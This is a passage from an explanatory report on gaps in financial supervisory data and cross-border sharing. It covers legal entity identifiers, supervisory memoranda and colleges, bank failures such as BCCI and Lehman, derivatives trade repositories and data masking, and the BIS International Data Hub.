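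An LEI identifies a legal entity, not a whole group. If the fund borrowed through three subsidiaries, each would have its own code, and the authority would also need to know that they had the same owner. The LEI system therefore collects information on each firm's direct and ultimate parents. That work was still in progress when the Irving Fisher Committee, a network of central bank statisticians at the BIS, reviewed the subject in its *Guidance Note 3* (2023). The committee found that central banks used the LEI extensively, especially in Europe, but often alongside older national codes. Coverage of firms outside finance, particularly small ones, remained modest.

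The LEI spread furthest where the law required it. Since 2018, for example, investment firms in the EU may not trade on behalf of a client company that has no LEI. A small manufacturer that never trades securities has little reason to get one, which probably explains much of the weak coverage. Even with legal backing, it took about ten years to get from the failure of Lehman Brothers to that rule.

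### What scoring achieved without sanctions

The IMF and FSB give some of the credit for the first two phases to their "peer pressure mechanism" and to political support from the G20. They ran the programme, so they had reason to judge it favourably, and it is hard to know what countries would have done without it. Many would have improved their statistics after 2008 anyway. Participating economies also valued the workshops and conferences, where they could learn from one another.

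Still, I would not dismiss the scores.

They probably worked best where a central bank or ministry already held the raw data and mainly needed a reason to process and publish them. They achieved less where private firms or other agencies held the data. In 2025, economies still named access to private, administrative and regulatory data as a main obstacle, along with shortages of staff and money.

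Scoring also favours data that governments can publish. Under the third phase's definition, an economy closes a gap only by publishing the data on an official website. Data on large banks' common exposures, among the most useful to come out of the second phase, would not count because only a few authorities may see them.

### Hedge funds, from 1998 to 2026

The oldest gap on the list is still open. A hedge fund can buy bonds with 95 percent borrowed money, so a 5 percent fall in their price would lose it all of its own money. The fund's regulator may know how much it has borrowed in total, even if no single lender does, but not whether funds in other countries have made the same bet.

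In October 1998, weeks after a group of banks rescued the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, finance officials from 22 economies recommended a working party to examine how to collect and publish data on the international exposures of investment banks, hedge funds and other large investors. According to the IMF and FSB, nobody took the idea forward. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and in 2009 the IMF and FSB recommended revisiting the proposal.

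Non-banks have since become much larger. They grew by 9.4 percent in 2024, twice as fast as banks, and hold 51 percent of the world's financial assets, according to XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026). The FSB also struggles to measure private credit, which is lending to companies by funds and other non-banks. Its estimate of the market's size ranges from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and it finds it hard to measure how much the funds borrow and how exposed banks are to them, according to The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across $2T private credit market*.

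In July 2025 the FSB published final recommendations on non-bank leverage, which let each country choose its own measures (FSB, 2025). To deal with the missing data, it has set up a small task force under Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB (FSB workplan, 2025). The FSB sorts the problems into four kinds: authorities may lack data, have poor data, not make good use of the data, or be unable to share them. The task force is starting with one test case, funds that borrow to trade government bonds. The FSB intended to finish a report on it by mid-2026, but it is unclear whether it has published one.

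This history suggests that finding a data gap is often easier than closing it. Officials had identified the danger from investment banks and hedge funds a decade before 2008. A list of missing data, on hedge funds or on AI, does little until someone has to act on it. Crises have usually prompted that action. The IMF began work on its financial soundness indicators after the crises of the 1990s, and the G20 began the Data Gaps Initiative after 2008.

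The work on platform lending and digital money is an attempt to start earlier, while the markets are still fairly small. Their size makes it easier to agree on definitions, but also to postpone the work. Eight of the 25 economies say that data on digital money are not an immediate priority. One of them, Argentina, already requires crypto firms to report to its securities regulator, but does not ask them for the figures needed for the G20 template.

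In December 2018, Japan began collecting data on individual securities financing transactions, as the second phase had recommended. Because collection began before the pandemic unsettled markets in March 2020, the Bank of Japan could later use the data to study how the network of borrowers and lenders in government bonds had behaved under stress.

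## Sharing between countries: memoranda and supervisory colleges

Some of the data a supervisor lacks are already in another country's files. If three of the ten banks that lent to the hedge fund in the earlier example are foreign, their supervisors can find out about the loans. But those supervisors may pass the information on only if their secrecy laws allow it, and they will want to know what happens to it afterwards. Supervisors usually set out what they will share, and how they will protect it, in a written arrangement called a memorandum of understanding. For a large international bank, they also form a supervisory college, a standing group of the bank's home and host supervisors.

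### A memorandum, clause by clause

The ECB's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) with the New York State Department of Financial Services is fairly typical. Suppose the ECB supervises a French bank and is worried about property loans at its New York branch.

The memorandum's stated purpose is to help each side supervise banks that operate in both places. Either side may refuse to help if the law or the public interest forbids it, if helping would interfere with an investigation, or if it lacks the resources. These grounds are broad enough that an authority that wants to refuse can usually find one that applies.

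The ECB requests information by writing to a named contact in New York. It states the facts behind the request, the supervisory task the information is for, and anything it already knows that might help. In an emergency it can telephone and confirm in writing within five working days. If New York refuses, it should give its reasons where practicable. Each side should also volunteer news of any event that could seriously harm a bank's operations in the other's territory.

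The ECB may use what it receives only for lawful supervisory purposes, and needs New York's written consent before passing it to anyone else. New York can refuse or set conditions. The two sides agreed on some exceptions in advance. The ECB may pass information to the 21 national supervisors it works with, and New York may pass it to the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Each recipient must need the information to supervise the bank in question and must promise not to pass it on. The side that supplied the information learns of these transfers afterwards, through a monthly notice.

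If a court ordered the ECB to hand over New York's letter, the ECB would tell New York who wanted it and why, as far as the law permits. If New York objected, the ECB would take reasonable steps within the law to resist, such as challenging the order or warning that disclosure could mean it receives less information in future. Under a memorandum between American agencies, published by the Department of Justice, an agency may comply with a valid court order, or with a demand from an authorised committee of Congress if the agency considers compliance compulsory. It also agrees not to oppose the agency that supplied the information if that agency goes to court to keep it confidential.

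For a routine inspection of the branch, the ECB gives at least a month's notice, with the scope, the dates and the names of the lead inspectors. New York decides whether its staff will take part, and can ask for the findings. Customer files are often the hardest part of such a visit. Under one method in the Basel Committee's guidelines, host examiners review the sensitive files themselves and then evaluate the results jointly with the visitors. If the visitors discover something that is a serious crime under their own law, they may have to report it to prosecutors at home, and should tell the host before they do.

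Supervisors have recently extended these arrangements to technology companies that banks depend on. Under the FCA's *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information*, which British and EU authorities signed in January 2026, EU authorities can inspect a critical supplier's British premises only if the supplier consents. Banks have no such veto under the ECB's memorandum with New York. For suppliers that both sides have designated critical, the EU authorities may assume the British authorities have no objection if they don't reply within 15 business days.

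### Promises that no court will enforce

The ECB's memorandum with New York creates no enforceable rights. The two sides settle disagreements by consultation, and either can leave with 30 days' notice, though it must keep protecting the information it has received.

Supervisors have good reasons for keeping such memoranda non-binding. They generally have no power to make treaties, and they cannot promise to do what their own legislature forbids, as some have found with derivatives data. They also want to talk freely. The Basel Committee's *Essential elements of a statement of cooperation between banking supervisors* (2001), which sets out model clauses, warns that too prescriptive a text might leave supervisors "constrained in their ability to communicate". For example, an official whose memorandum lists the kinds of information that can be shared may hesitate to call a counterpart about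 anything not on the list.

The main penalty for breaking a promise is that the other side will probably share less next time. This deters authorities reasonably well when they expect to deal with each other for decades, but much less in the last week before a bank fails, when the present exchange matters more than the next one.

### Why the EU checks secrecy laws first

Article 55 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive lets supervisors agree to share information with a non-EU authority only if that authority's secrecy rules are at least equivalent to the EU's. This is because an official in Frankfurt who leaks a bank's file breaks EU and national law, but once the file has been sent to Peru, for example, only Peru can effectively punish a leak there.

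The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, assesses foreign confidentiality rules so that each national supervisor doesn't have to do so from scratch. It looks at what information the rules treat as confidential, who must keep it secret, what they may use it for, when they may disclose it, and the penalties for a breach. The EBA's *Guidelines amending Guidelines on equivalence of confidentiality regimes* (2025), which have applied since May 2026, list the main British financial supervisors, Peru's banking superintendency and China's National Financial Regulatory Administration among the authorities judged equivalent.

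A finding of equivalence does not oblige anyone to share information. It also rests heavily on statutes and codes of conduct, which are weaker evidence of how officials would behave under pressure from their government. In its guidelines, the Basel Committee treats this as a separate question and asks supervisors to consider "reliability" as well as legal equivalence. Reliability includes the other country's judicial and political credibility and its regulator's track record.

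The ECB's *Memorandum of Understanding for supervisory cooperation* with the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, signed in 2019 to prepare for Brexit, lets any party leave if it no longer considers the other side's secrecy rules equivalent. The EBA's *Final draft Regulatory Technical Standards on cooperation and colleges of supervisors* (2026) also require equivalence. Non-EU authorities can attend the colleges that supervise foreign banks' branches in the EU only as observers, and only if their secrecy rules are considered equivalent.

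### Who gets into a college

The Basel Committee consolidated its guidance on colleges in January 2026. The home supervisor designs the college and has wide discretion over whom to invite. A host country may qualify if it accounts for a large share of the group's risk, if the bank manages a region or runs its risk management from there, or if the bank is important to the local economy. If the group owns a large insurer, the home supervisor can also invite the insurance supervisor to some meetings. It can ask the bank's managers to attend part of a meeting to explain their plans.

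Suppose a bank has half of its risk-weighted assets at home, 40 percent in three important host countries and 10 percent in twelve minor ones. The home supervisor might arrange things as follows.

| Forum | Members | What they would typically see |
|---|---|---|
| Core college | Home and 3 important hosts | Detailed risk assessments, capital and liquidity plans |
| Universal college | The same 4, plus 9 minor hosts | The general risk profile and how each authority supervises the bank |
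| Contacts outside the college | 3 minor hosts | Calls with the home supervisor, regional workshops |
| Crisis management group | Home and 2 or 3 important hosts, with their resolution authorities and central banks | Plans for rescuing or winding up the bank |

Suppose the core college learns that the bank's cash position is worsening. The home supervisor should promptly tell other members about any resulting decision that could affect them, but may keep the liquidity plan within the core. A minor host might therefore learn that the bank has to hold more cash without learning how close it came to running out. If one of the three supervisors outside the college asks why, the home supervisor should explain.

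The home supervisor might well get these choices wrong for a country where the bank's business is a small part of the group but a large part of the local market. Beck (2025), a summary of the economist Thorsten Beck's research, gives the example of the Italian bank UniCredit in Bosnia and Herzegovina. In 2017 UniCredit had 24 percent of the Bosnian market, but its subsidiary there made up only 0.4 percent of the group's balance sheet. Under the Basel guidelines, home supervisors should also consider local importance, which would favour including Bosnia.

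Inviting everyone has drawbacks too. The Basel Committee warns that the size of a college can be "inversely proportional to the effective sharing of information". If all 16 supervisors in the example wanted bilateral memoranda with each other, they would need 120 (16 × 15 ÷ 2), whereas the four in the core college would need only six. A single confidentiality agreement for the whole college can replace these memoranda, but leaks would remain a problem. If each authority independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4 percent with four authorities and 15 percent with sixteen. It would also be harder to identify the source of a leak among sixteen authorities, so each would have less to fear from leaking.

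### What a college does, and what it leaves to others

The home supervisor also does most of the administrative work. It circulates papers, records what members agreed to do, keeps the contact lists current and coordinates requests to the bank so that members don't ask for the same information separately. For the largest banks, the core college should meet at least partly in person at least once a year. The guidelines also treat phone calls, letters and emails between supervisors as part of the college.

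Colleges generally don't make decisions. Each supervisor is bound by its own country's law, and a host supervisor that let a majority vote decide how much capital a local bank needs would struggle to justify the result to its parliament. Members can divide up an inspection or agree on a common message to the bank, but each remains responsible for its own part of the group. EU law goes further and requires colleges to work towards joint decisions on risk and capital.

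The most important international banks have crisis management groups, which take over from the supervisory college when a bank is close to failing. These groups bring together supervisors, central banks and the resolution authorities, which wind up or restructure failing banks. They plan in advance which parts of the bank to keep running and who will act. According to the guidelines, it isn't always clear when the college should hand over to the group. Supervisors outside the group should get updates if a failure could hurt them badly, but the overview of the plans they receive may be quite general.

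The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) describes how this worked earlier, based on surveys of the Committee's members. Information-sharing had improved since 2015, and members generally thought they received an appropriate amount. Home supervisors were more enthusiastic than hosts. Legal limits, "real or perceived", still prevented some sharing, and respondents complained that memoranda could not be enforced. Most host supervisors said they contributed little or nothing to discussions of crisis planning. Those who attended every two years or less were less satisfied than those who came every year, though it is unclear whether attending rarely made them less satisfied or they attended rarely because the meetings were unhelpful.

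These are officials' opinions of their own system in a fairly calm period. Actual bank failures are better evidence.

### What supervisors kept from one another

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International, or BCCI, operated in about 70 countries. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked largely from London. No supervisor was effectively responsible for the whole group, and until 1987 the two main banks even had different auditors. Several supervisors then formed a college, but each still saw mainly its own part of the group. In the United States, the Federal Reserve supervised First American, a Washington bank, for years without knowing that BCCI controlled it. In 1990 the auditors told the Bank of England about very large losses at BCCI. According to a 1992 US Senate report by John Kerry and Hank Brown,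 the Bank of England, the auditors and BCCI's Abu Dhabi shareholders then kept the bank's true condition secret while they tried to rescue it. Authorities in several countries closed BCCI together in July 1991, after another auditors' report described fraud on a huge scale. The following year the Basel Committee set a minimum standard that every international banking group should have a capable home supervisor overseeing it as a whole.

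By 2008 Iceland's banks did have a clear home supervisor, but it didn't pass on the bad news. Landsbanki, one of the three largest, collected savings online in Britain through a branch, under the name Icesave. Because it was a branch, Iceland was mainly responsible for supervising it and insuring its deposits. In February 2008 the governors of Iceland's central bank privately warned ministers that the banks were in serious danger, according to the commission that later investigated the collapse for Iceland's parliament. In May, Landsbanki started taking Icesave deposits in the Netherlands. In August the Icelandic supervisor announced that the banks had passed its stress test. Landsbanki failed in October, and the Dutch central bank later complained that the Icelandic authorities had misled it.

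The Icelandic authorities had a powerful motive to stay quiet. A frank warning could have led Britain and the Netherlands to restrict the branches, cutting off money that Landsbanki badly needed. The authorities may also have been too optimistic, and it is hard to separate the two explanations. Britain showed what they had to fear after the collapse, when it used an anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's British assets.

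Even within the United States, regulators did not reliably share information about Lehman Brothers, which failed in September 2008. The court-appointed bankruptcy examiner found that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York both had staff monitoring the firm but did not tell each other everything they knew about its cash. Lehman's London business relied on the firm's New York office to collect its spare cash each evening and return what it needed the next day. Over the final weekend, the London directors learned that New York would send no more cash. The administrators who took over the London business said that about $8 billion had gone to New York before the failure. British officials had little opportunity to stop a transfer that looked like part of the firm's normal routine.

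The arrangements for Credit Suisse, which nearly failed in 2023, were much better. Between 2018 and 2022, the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, recorded 382 points that the bank needed to fix. From autumn 2022, Swiss, British and American authorities in the core of the crisis management group prepared together for a possible failure. In an October 2023 review, the Financial Stability Board judged that this cooperation had gone well but called for better communication with host authorities outside the core. The Swiss presumably kept the group small partly because a leak could have caused the bank to fail.

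Instead of using the resolution plan, the Swiss authorities announced on March 19, 2023, that UBS, another Swiss bank, would buy Credit Suisse. Shareholders received about 3 billion francs, while holders of some 16 billion francs of special bonds got nothing. The next day, EU authorities said publicly that in the EU, shareholders would normally take losses before such bondholders. It is unclear how much warning they had, but they clearly thought investors in EU banks needed reassurance.

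### Why bad news stops at the border

Suppose a weakened bank needs 45 in cash to survive the next month and has 30 at home and 30 in a foreign subsidiary. If the home supervisor says nothing, the bank can move 15 from the subsidiary and survive. If the home supervisor warns the host supervisor, the host may ring-fence the subsidiary, ordering it to keep all of its cash in the country. The parent would then have only 30, so the warning could cause the bank to fail.

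The host's position is just as reasonable. If the bank turns out to need 70 rather than 45, it fails even after taking all 30 from the subsidiary, leaving no cash to repay the subsidiary's depositors. A host that foresees this may demand, before any warning, that the subsidiary hold plenty of cash locally, which makes the group weaker everywhere else. A host can also have reasons to keep quiet, since the parent might abandon a subsidiary that it learns is in trouble.

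No wording in a memorandum removes this conflict. The ECB's memorandum with the British authorities commits both sides to seek joint solutions in a crisis, but each keeps the right to act alone to protect its own financial system. In a 2011 World Bank paper, *Cross border banking supervision*, D'Hulster described how the incentives of home and host supervisors diverge. She concluded that as a bank's health declines, the conflicts get worse and cooperation breaks down, unless the countries have agreed in advance how to handle a failure and divide the losses. In the journal version, *Cross-border banking supervision*, she also stresses the danger to host countries whose banking systems are mostly foreign-owned.

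A 2013 study by Beck, Radomir Todorov and Wolf Wagner found some statistical evidence that supervisors give less weight to costs that fall abroad. It measured how bad a bank's condition had become before its supervisor intervened, using the price of insuring the bank's debt against default. A high price suggests that the supervisor waited a long time. Supervisors intervened later in banks with more foreign assets and deposits, and earlier in banks with more foreign shareholders. This is what we would expect if supervisors put their own country's interests first. Foreign depositors and borrowers bear part of the cost of a failure, so the home country loses less by waiting. Shareholders gain most from letting a weak bank gamble on recovery, so the home country gains less by waiting if they are foreign.

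### When countries cooperate, and what they get for it

Cooperation also has drawbacks, because a common policy may suit neither country. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner studied data on 93 countries from 1995 to 2013 and found that two countries were more likely to have a supervisory agreement if their banks and capital markets were closely linked, and less likely if they were very different. The same factors predicted closer forms of cooperation, such as a common supervisor. This helps explain why the euro area made the ECB the supervisor of its large banks in 2014, while most other pairs of countries only exchange information.

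The same study found that more cooperation was associated with greater stability, but only among the smaller international banks. One of its measures of stability was the Z-score, which is a bank's average return plus its capital, both as percentages of assets, divided by the standard deviation of its return. A bank with capital of 10 percent, an average return of 1 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent scores 11. If the standard deviation doubles, the score falls to 5.5, so a loss big enough to wipe out the bank's capital would be much less unusual. The improvement came from banks holding safer assets, not more capital, which fits the idea that supervisors use shared information to spot risks they can't see from a distance.

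This is encouraging but not conclusive. Countries that sign agreements may also have better supervisors. The data cover agreements and forms of cooperation, not what officials told each other. The lack of an effect for the largest banks is discouraging, because their failures do the most damage.

Beck and the same co-authors offer a partial explanation in a later study of banking groups from 47 home countries with subsidiaries in 116 host countries. When a home supervisor began to cooperate with some host supervisors, the group's subsidiaries in other countries lent more, borrowed more and became more likely to fail. The largest banks have the most countries to move risk to. The effect was weaker where the subsidiary's own supervisor was strict or was part of the cooperation.

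Some of this extra lending was probably useful. In another working paper, the three economists found that it went mainly to sound firms, which then invested more and earned higher profits.

The choice is less attractive for small host countries. The Vienna Initiative, a forum for banks and authorities in emerging Europe, noted that some host supervisors were not represented in the colleges whose actions affected them. Ring-fencing is one of the few protections such a supervisor controls, but it reduces the benefits of having foreign banks.

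## When the law blocks foreign access: derivatives trade repositories

After the 2008 crisis, governments built databases of derivatives, called trade repositories. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's default. A repository might hold the same facts as a file that a supervisor can't get from a foreign counterpart, but for years the authorities of one country could rarely see the data in another's repositories.

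Banks trade many derivatives "over the counter", meaning that two parties agree a contract privately instead of using an exchange. In 2008, authorities could not trace the risks of credit default swaps traded this way, including those that the insurer AIG had sold to banks on both sides of the Atlantic. In September 2009 the G20's leaders agreed that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories. They wanted to make the market more transparent, reduce systemic risk and catch market abuse.

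Lyudvig (2026), in *DERIVSOURCE*, reports that firms traded $478.2 trillion of interest rate derivatives under American reporting rules in the first nine months of 2026. This is the total notional amount, which the parties use to calculate their payments and which is far larger than what they stand to lose.

### One contract, two databases

A legislature can compel only the firms within its reach, so each country wrote its own reporting rule. Suppose a fund in a third country that has no reporting rule has a contract for 100 with a French bank and another for 100 with an American bank. The two banks also have a contract for 50 with each other. The French bank reports 150 to a European repository, and the American bank reports 150 to an American one. Each authority sees only 100 of the fund's 200 in contracts. If the two authorities add their databases together, they get 300 instead of the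 true 250, because both databases contain the contract between the banks.

The industry first tried to concentrate reporting in a few repositories. Competition and national rules then multiplied them, according to the FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015), in which the board's members examined one another's laws. By September 2015 there were 20 repositories in 17 of the FSB's 24 member countries. Seven members, including Hong Kong, India and South Korea, did not let firms use a foreign repository to satisfy domestic rules. Each repository could choose its own data formats, and firms left fields blank or wrote dates in different ways.

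### Laws that stop a bank naming its client

Suppose a New York bank agrees a swap with a client in Seoul. American rules require the bank to name the client when it reports the trade, but Korean law may forbid this without the client's consent. In the 2015 review, twelve FSB members, including Australia, France, Japan and Switzerland, said that reporting under foreign rules required such consent in at least some cases.

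Banks can easily get consent from a new client, who is signing other documents anyway. An existing client who plans no further trades has little reason to reply to a request. Banks also complained that they could not get consent from governments and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money. Some laws let a client consent once to all future trades, while others required consent for each trade.

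Blocking statutes are a different obstacle because they restrict disclosure to foreign authorities even when the client consents. Mexico's secrecy rules stopped firms from directly reporting trades made in Mexico to an unrecognised foreign repository, even with consent. Saudi Arabia required its central bank's approval. Until 2016, Swiss firms needed a federal authority's permission because of the criminal code.

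Not every claimed barrier was real. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, had given American regulators a list of 20 jurisdictions whose laws might prevent banks from naming clients. The list included France, which has a blocking statute, but French authorities said the statute covered only evidence for foreign legal proceedings, not routine reporting. The FSB found that some regulators had mainly taken firms' word for such barriers. Banks' lawyers have good reason to be cautious, since a bank gains nothing by naming its clients and risks prosecution if the law turns out to forbid it.

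### What masking hides

Some regulators responded by letting firms mask a trade, which means reporting it without identifying the other party. The table shows six invented trades in one repository. In each, a bank has bought protection against default by the same property company. The largest seller is Alder, a foreign fund. Only Bank E has Alder's consent to name it.

| Buyer | Actual seller | Seller in the repository | Amount, $ million |
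|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | Birch | Birch | 40 |
| Bank B | Cedar | Cedar | 50 |
| Bank C | Alder | Masked | 60 |
| Bank D | Alder | Masked | 50 |
| Bank E | Alder | Alder | 30 |
| Bank F | Alder | Masked | 70 |

Alder has sold $210 million of the $300 million, so if the property company defaults, four banks will depend on one fund. An authority reading the repository would see Cedar as the largest named seller, with $50 million, and Alder as the smallest, with $30 million. It would know that $180 million was masked, but not whether this came from one seller or three. To the authority, Alder's total could be anything from $30 million to $210 million.

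American rules required firms to replace the missing name with a code for the client. The code helps an authority add up one bank's trades with that client. But if Banks C, D and F each choose their own code for Alder, Alder will still look like three sellers.

Masking was fairly rare. The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018), a follow-up to the 2015 review, reported that firms had masked 2.5 percent of open trades in Australia and 3.4 percent in Singapore. The masked trades tended to be smaller than average, though at one repository they made up 11 percent of equity derivatives by value. Masking therefore probably did little damage to statistics on the market as a whole. But masked trades are concentrated among clients from certain countries, so an authority could be missing most of one fund's trades even if only 1 percent of all trades were masked.

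The rates may also be too low. EU authorities reported zero masking, saying that EU rules do not allow it. But banks told the FSB that they masked some trades reported under EU rules, citing the laws of 54 jurisdictions. The FSB asked firms about such discrepancies, with "limited success".

### A promise that nobody signed

An authority can have direct access to a trade repository, which lets it log in and search the data itself, or indirect access, which means asking the repository's own regulator. Direct access is better for monitoring risk, because an authority often doesn't know in advance which firm to ask about.

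To access data in EU trade repositories, a foreign authority whose country had no repository of its own needed only a memorandum of understanding with ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. If its country did have one, it also needed an international agreement between that country and the EU. American regulators said this would count as a treaty, which they might have no power to make. The stricter requirement therefore applied to the countries with the most data to exchange, and none of them sought an agreement.

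The American condition came from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation. Before another authority could consult a repository, it had to promise to indemnify the repository and its American regulator, which meant paying any costs of lawsuits over the data it received. In a debate recorded as *Swap Data Repository and Clearinghouse Indemnification Correction Act of 2015* in the Congressional Record (2015), the Democrat Maxine Waters said Congress had meant to protect regulators and repositories from burdensome litigation. But other regulators had no authority to pay future legal bills, and many foreign legal systems had no concept of indemnification.

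Canada was probably the most awkward case. All the repositories that took Canadian reports were in the United States. The Ontario Securities Commission had also registered them, so it could search the Canadian trades directly. The Bank of Canada could not do so without signing the indemnity, even though Canadian firms had reported those trades under Canadian rules. The Bank might have been able to get the data through the securities regulators, but nobody had tested this. The indemnity clause also applied to American agencies other than the repository's own regulator.

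No authority, foreign or domestic, ever signed such an agreement with an American swap repository, according to *Amendments to the Swap Data Access Provisions of Part 49* (2018), published by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC, which regulates most of the American swaps market, had tried to soften the clause in 2012. It exempted foreign authorities that looked only at data reported under their own rules, to repositories they had also authorised. The exemption did not help authorities that wanted to see American data.

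Almost nobody defended the clause, and the House had voted 420–2 for a similar repeal in an earlier Congress, but the repeal became law only in December 2015, as part of a transport bill. Days later, CFTC commissioner Giancarlo blamed the clause for preventing international sharing and said regulators still lacked a full view of who owed what to whom (*Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on Enactment of the FAST Act*, 2015). He also wanted other changes to Dodd-Frank, but the FSB's review supports his claim about sharing, since it found that no foreign authority had access to the American data.

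The CFTC did not finish rewriting its own rules until June 2018. A foreign authority must now satisfy the CFTC that it will keep the data confidential, and sign an arrangement to that effect. It may see only data relevant to its own jurisdiction. Once the authority delivers the signed arrangement, the repository has at most 180 days to give it access.

### Promises and results

After the 2015 review, FSB members agreed to 2018 deadlines. *Legal Barriers Hinder Use of Trade Reporting Data* (Basar, 2016) reports that the board's chair, Mark Carney, asked each member in March 2016 to set out its plans by June. A year before the deadlines, the FSB (2017) reported significant action by the EU, France, Singapore and the United States but "major gaps" elsewhere. The table shows the 2018 follow-up's findings, counting the EU as a 25th member.

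| Promise | Deadline | Position at the end of September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove barriers to full reporting | June 2018 | 22 of 25 had done so; Mexico and Saudi Arabia had not, and China's position was unclear |
| Stop masking new trades once barriers are gone | End of 2018 | Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the US still allowed some masking; Australia and Singapore had set end dates |
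| Create a legal route for foreign authorities | June 2018 | All except China, though many offered only indirect access or set difficult conditions |

The count of 22 is generous because the FSB treated a barrier as removed if a client's standing consent could overcome it. ISDA objected that having to collect consent was itself a barrier. Still, several countries changed their laws. France dropped its consent requirement in December 2016, and Singapore did the same for domestic reporting in October 2018.

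Actual sharing was far more limited. The FSB listed arrangements covering repository data between only ten of 171 possible pairs of member jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and none between the EU and the United States. Britain, one of the largest derivatives markets, neither gave repository data to foreign authorities nor received any from them, although as an EU member it could use repositories across the EU. No foreign authority had asked Switzerland for access.

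Some authorities may not have requested foreign data because they thought asking was pointless, while others were still learning to use their domestic data. If authorities had little use for foreign data, the legal barriers did less harm than the FSB assumed.

### The position in 2026

Common identifiers have made the most progress. The Legal Entity Identifier already identified the firms, and in 2017 international standard-setters published guidance on two more codes, one for each transaction and one for each type of product. If both banks in the earlier example record the same transaction code, an authority with both databases can count their contract once. The United States began to require the product code in January 2024, the EU in April and Britain in September, about 15 years after the G20's decision. The EU still uses a different product code for contracts traded on its own platforms.

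Access is harder to judge. The EU dropped its demand for an international agreement in 2019, but the European Commission must still approve each country that has its own repositories. The American rules still included a model agreement for foreign authorities, the CFTC's *Appendix B to Part 49*, in September 2026. It is unclear how many authorities use either route, since the FSB does not appear to have repeated its 2018 survey. Access became worse in one respect when Britain left the EU's single market. British authorities lost their automatic right to search EU repositories, and a contract between a London bank and a Paris bank now falls under two separate regimes.

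*One vision, two paths* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that those regimes are moving apart. ESMA wants to merge three EU reporting systems into one, though critics quoted in *Report once* (Wilkes, 2026) expect little benefit. *Lifeline keeps Europe's hopes afloat for single-sided reporting* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the EU is still debating whether both parties to a trade must report it. Having one party report would be cheaper, but regulators could no longer catch errors by comparing two reports of the same trade.

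### The cost of collecting first

Governments made reporting compulsory first and negotiated foreign access afterwards. By then, firms and repositories had built their systems around national rules, so every later change meant rebuilding those systems. Some of the lost information can probably never be recovered. South Korea told the FSB that unmasking past trades would be impossible for privacy reasons, and other members noted that old clients had no incentive to consent. In 2015 authorities could do more sophisticated analysis with an older repository, to which firms reported voluntarily, than with most of the new compulsory ones, because the new repositories' data were still too poor.

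However, there was a good case for acting quickly. Political interest in derivatives peaked in 2009, and waiting for an international agreement might have meant collecting nothing. Domestic data were useful on their own, for example to check which contracts went through a clearing house. The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in March 2021 also shows the risk of collecting data late. Archegos had used swaps with several banks to make huge bets on a few shares, and the banks lost more than $10 billion. The American rule requiring firms to report such swaps took effect only that November.

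Lawmakers could require early collection and provide for access at the same time. The EU's 2012 law made reporting compulsory and gave authorities in every member state direct access to the data they needed. This was easier because the member states already shared a legislature and a court. But Singapore and Australia managed something similar without either. Both licensed the same repository in Singapore, and two memoranda gave the Australian securities regulator and central bank direct access. If Congress had first asked a few foreign regulators whether they could sign the indemnity, it could have left it out of Dodd-Frank without delaying the collection of any trade data.

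## Pooling data: the BIS hub, the Office of Financial Research and the European Systemic Risk Board

Legal access to other authorities' files is of limited use until someone combines them, because a supervisor who writes to a foreign counterpart usually learns about one bank at a time. After the 2008 crisis, authorities set up three bodies that combine data from many firms. The International Data Hub at the BIS pools data on about 30 large banks. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the US Treasury, can compel American financial firms to supply data. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) looks for systemic risk across the EU's financial system, mostly using data that other authorities collect.

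### A table of banks and insurers

The idea behind the Hub is older than the crisis. *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference* (Hsu, 2023) describes a trade that many large banks liked in the mid-2000s and that seemed to carry no risk. A bank bought a top-rated security that paid, say, 0.25 percent a year, and bought credit default swaps on it for 0.15 percent. It kept the other 0.10 percent, or $10 million a year on $10 billion of securities. The sellers were mainly a few specialised bond insurers. The bank would lose money only if both the security and the insurer failed, which most models treated as nearly impossible, so the trade rarely appeared in reports to senior managers.

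Michael Hsu worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission at the time, and later ran one of the main American bank supervisors. Examiners at the commission and analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed the trade at about the same time and shared what they had found. They made a table of how much protection each bank had bought from each insurer, with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer. Here is such a table with invented figures, in billions of dollars.

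| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 | Insurer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Bank B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Bank C | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Bank D | 8 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 26 | 6 | 6 | 38 |

An examiner with only Bank A's file would see that the bank had bought 6 of protection from Insurer 1, but the first column shows that Insurer 1 has promised 26 in total. If the insurer can pay only 10, all four banks will lose most of that protection at once, probably just when they need it, because it has guaranteed similar securities for all of them. Hsu recalled that the real totals were "eye-opening", but gave no figures. Two of the three insurers he named, Ambac and FGIC, went bankrupt in 2010.

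During the 2008 crisis, supervisors from several countries used a common template to find out which banks were exposed to firms such as Lehman and AIG. They then regularly collected each bank's 20 largest exposures to other banks, to non-bank financial firms and to other companies. According to Hsu, when fears about Greek debt spread to other countries in 2011, these reports were the only way authorities could see in full banks' exposures to governments and to one another. Hsu was speaking at a celebration of the Hub, where he had little reason to dwell on what the reports had missed.

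### What banks report to the Hub

The Hub took over this work in March 2013, and the FSB (2013) announced the change the following month. The Hub expanded in three phases, which Tracy (2016) set out for securities regulators in *FSB Working Group on Data Gaps Implementation*.

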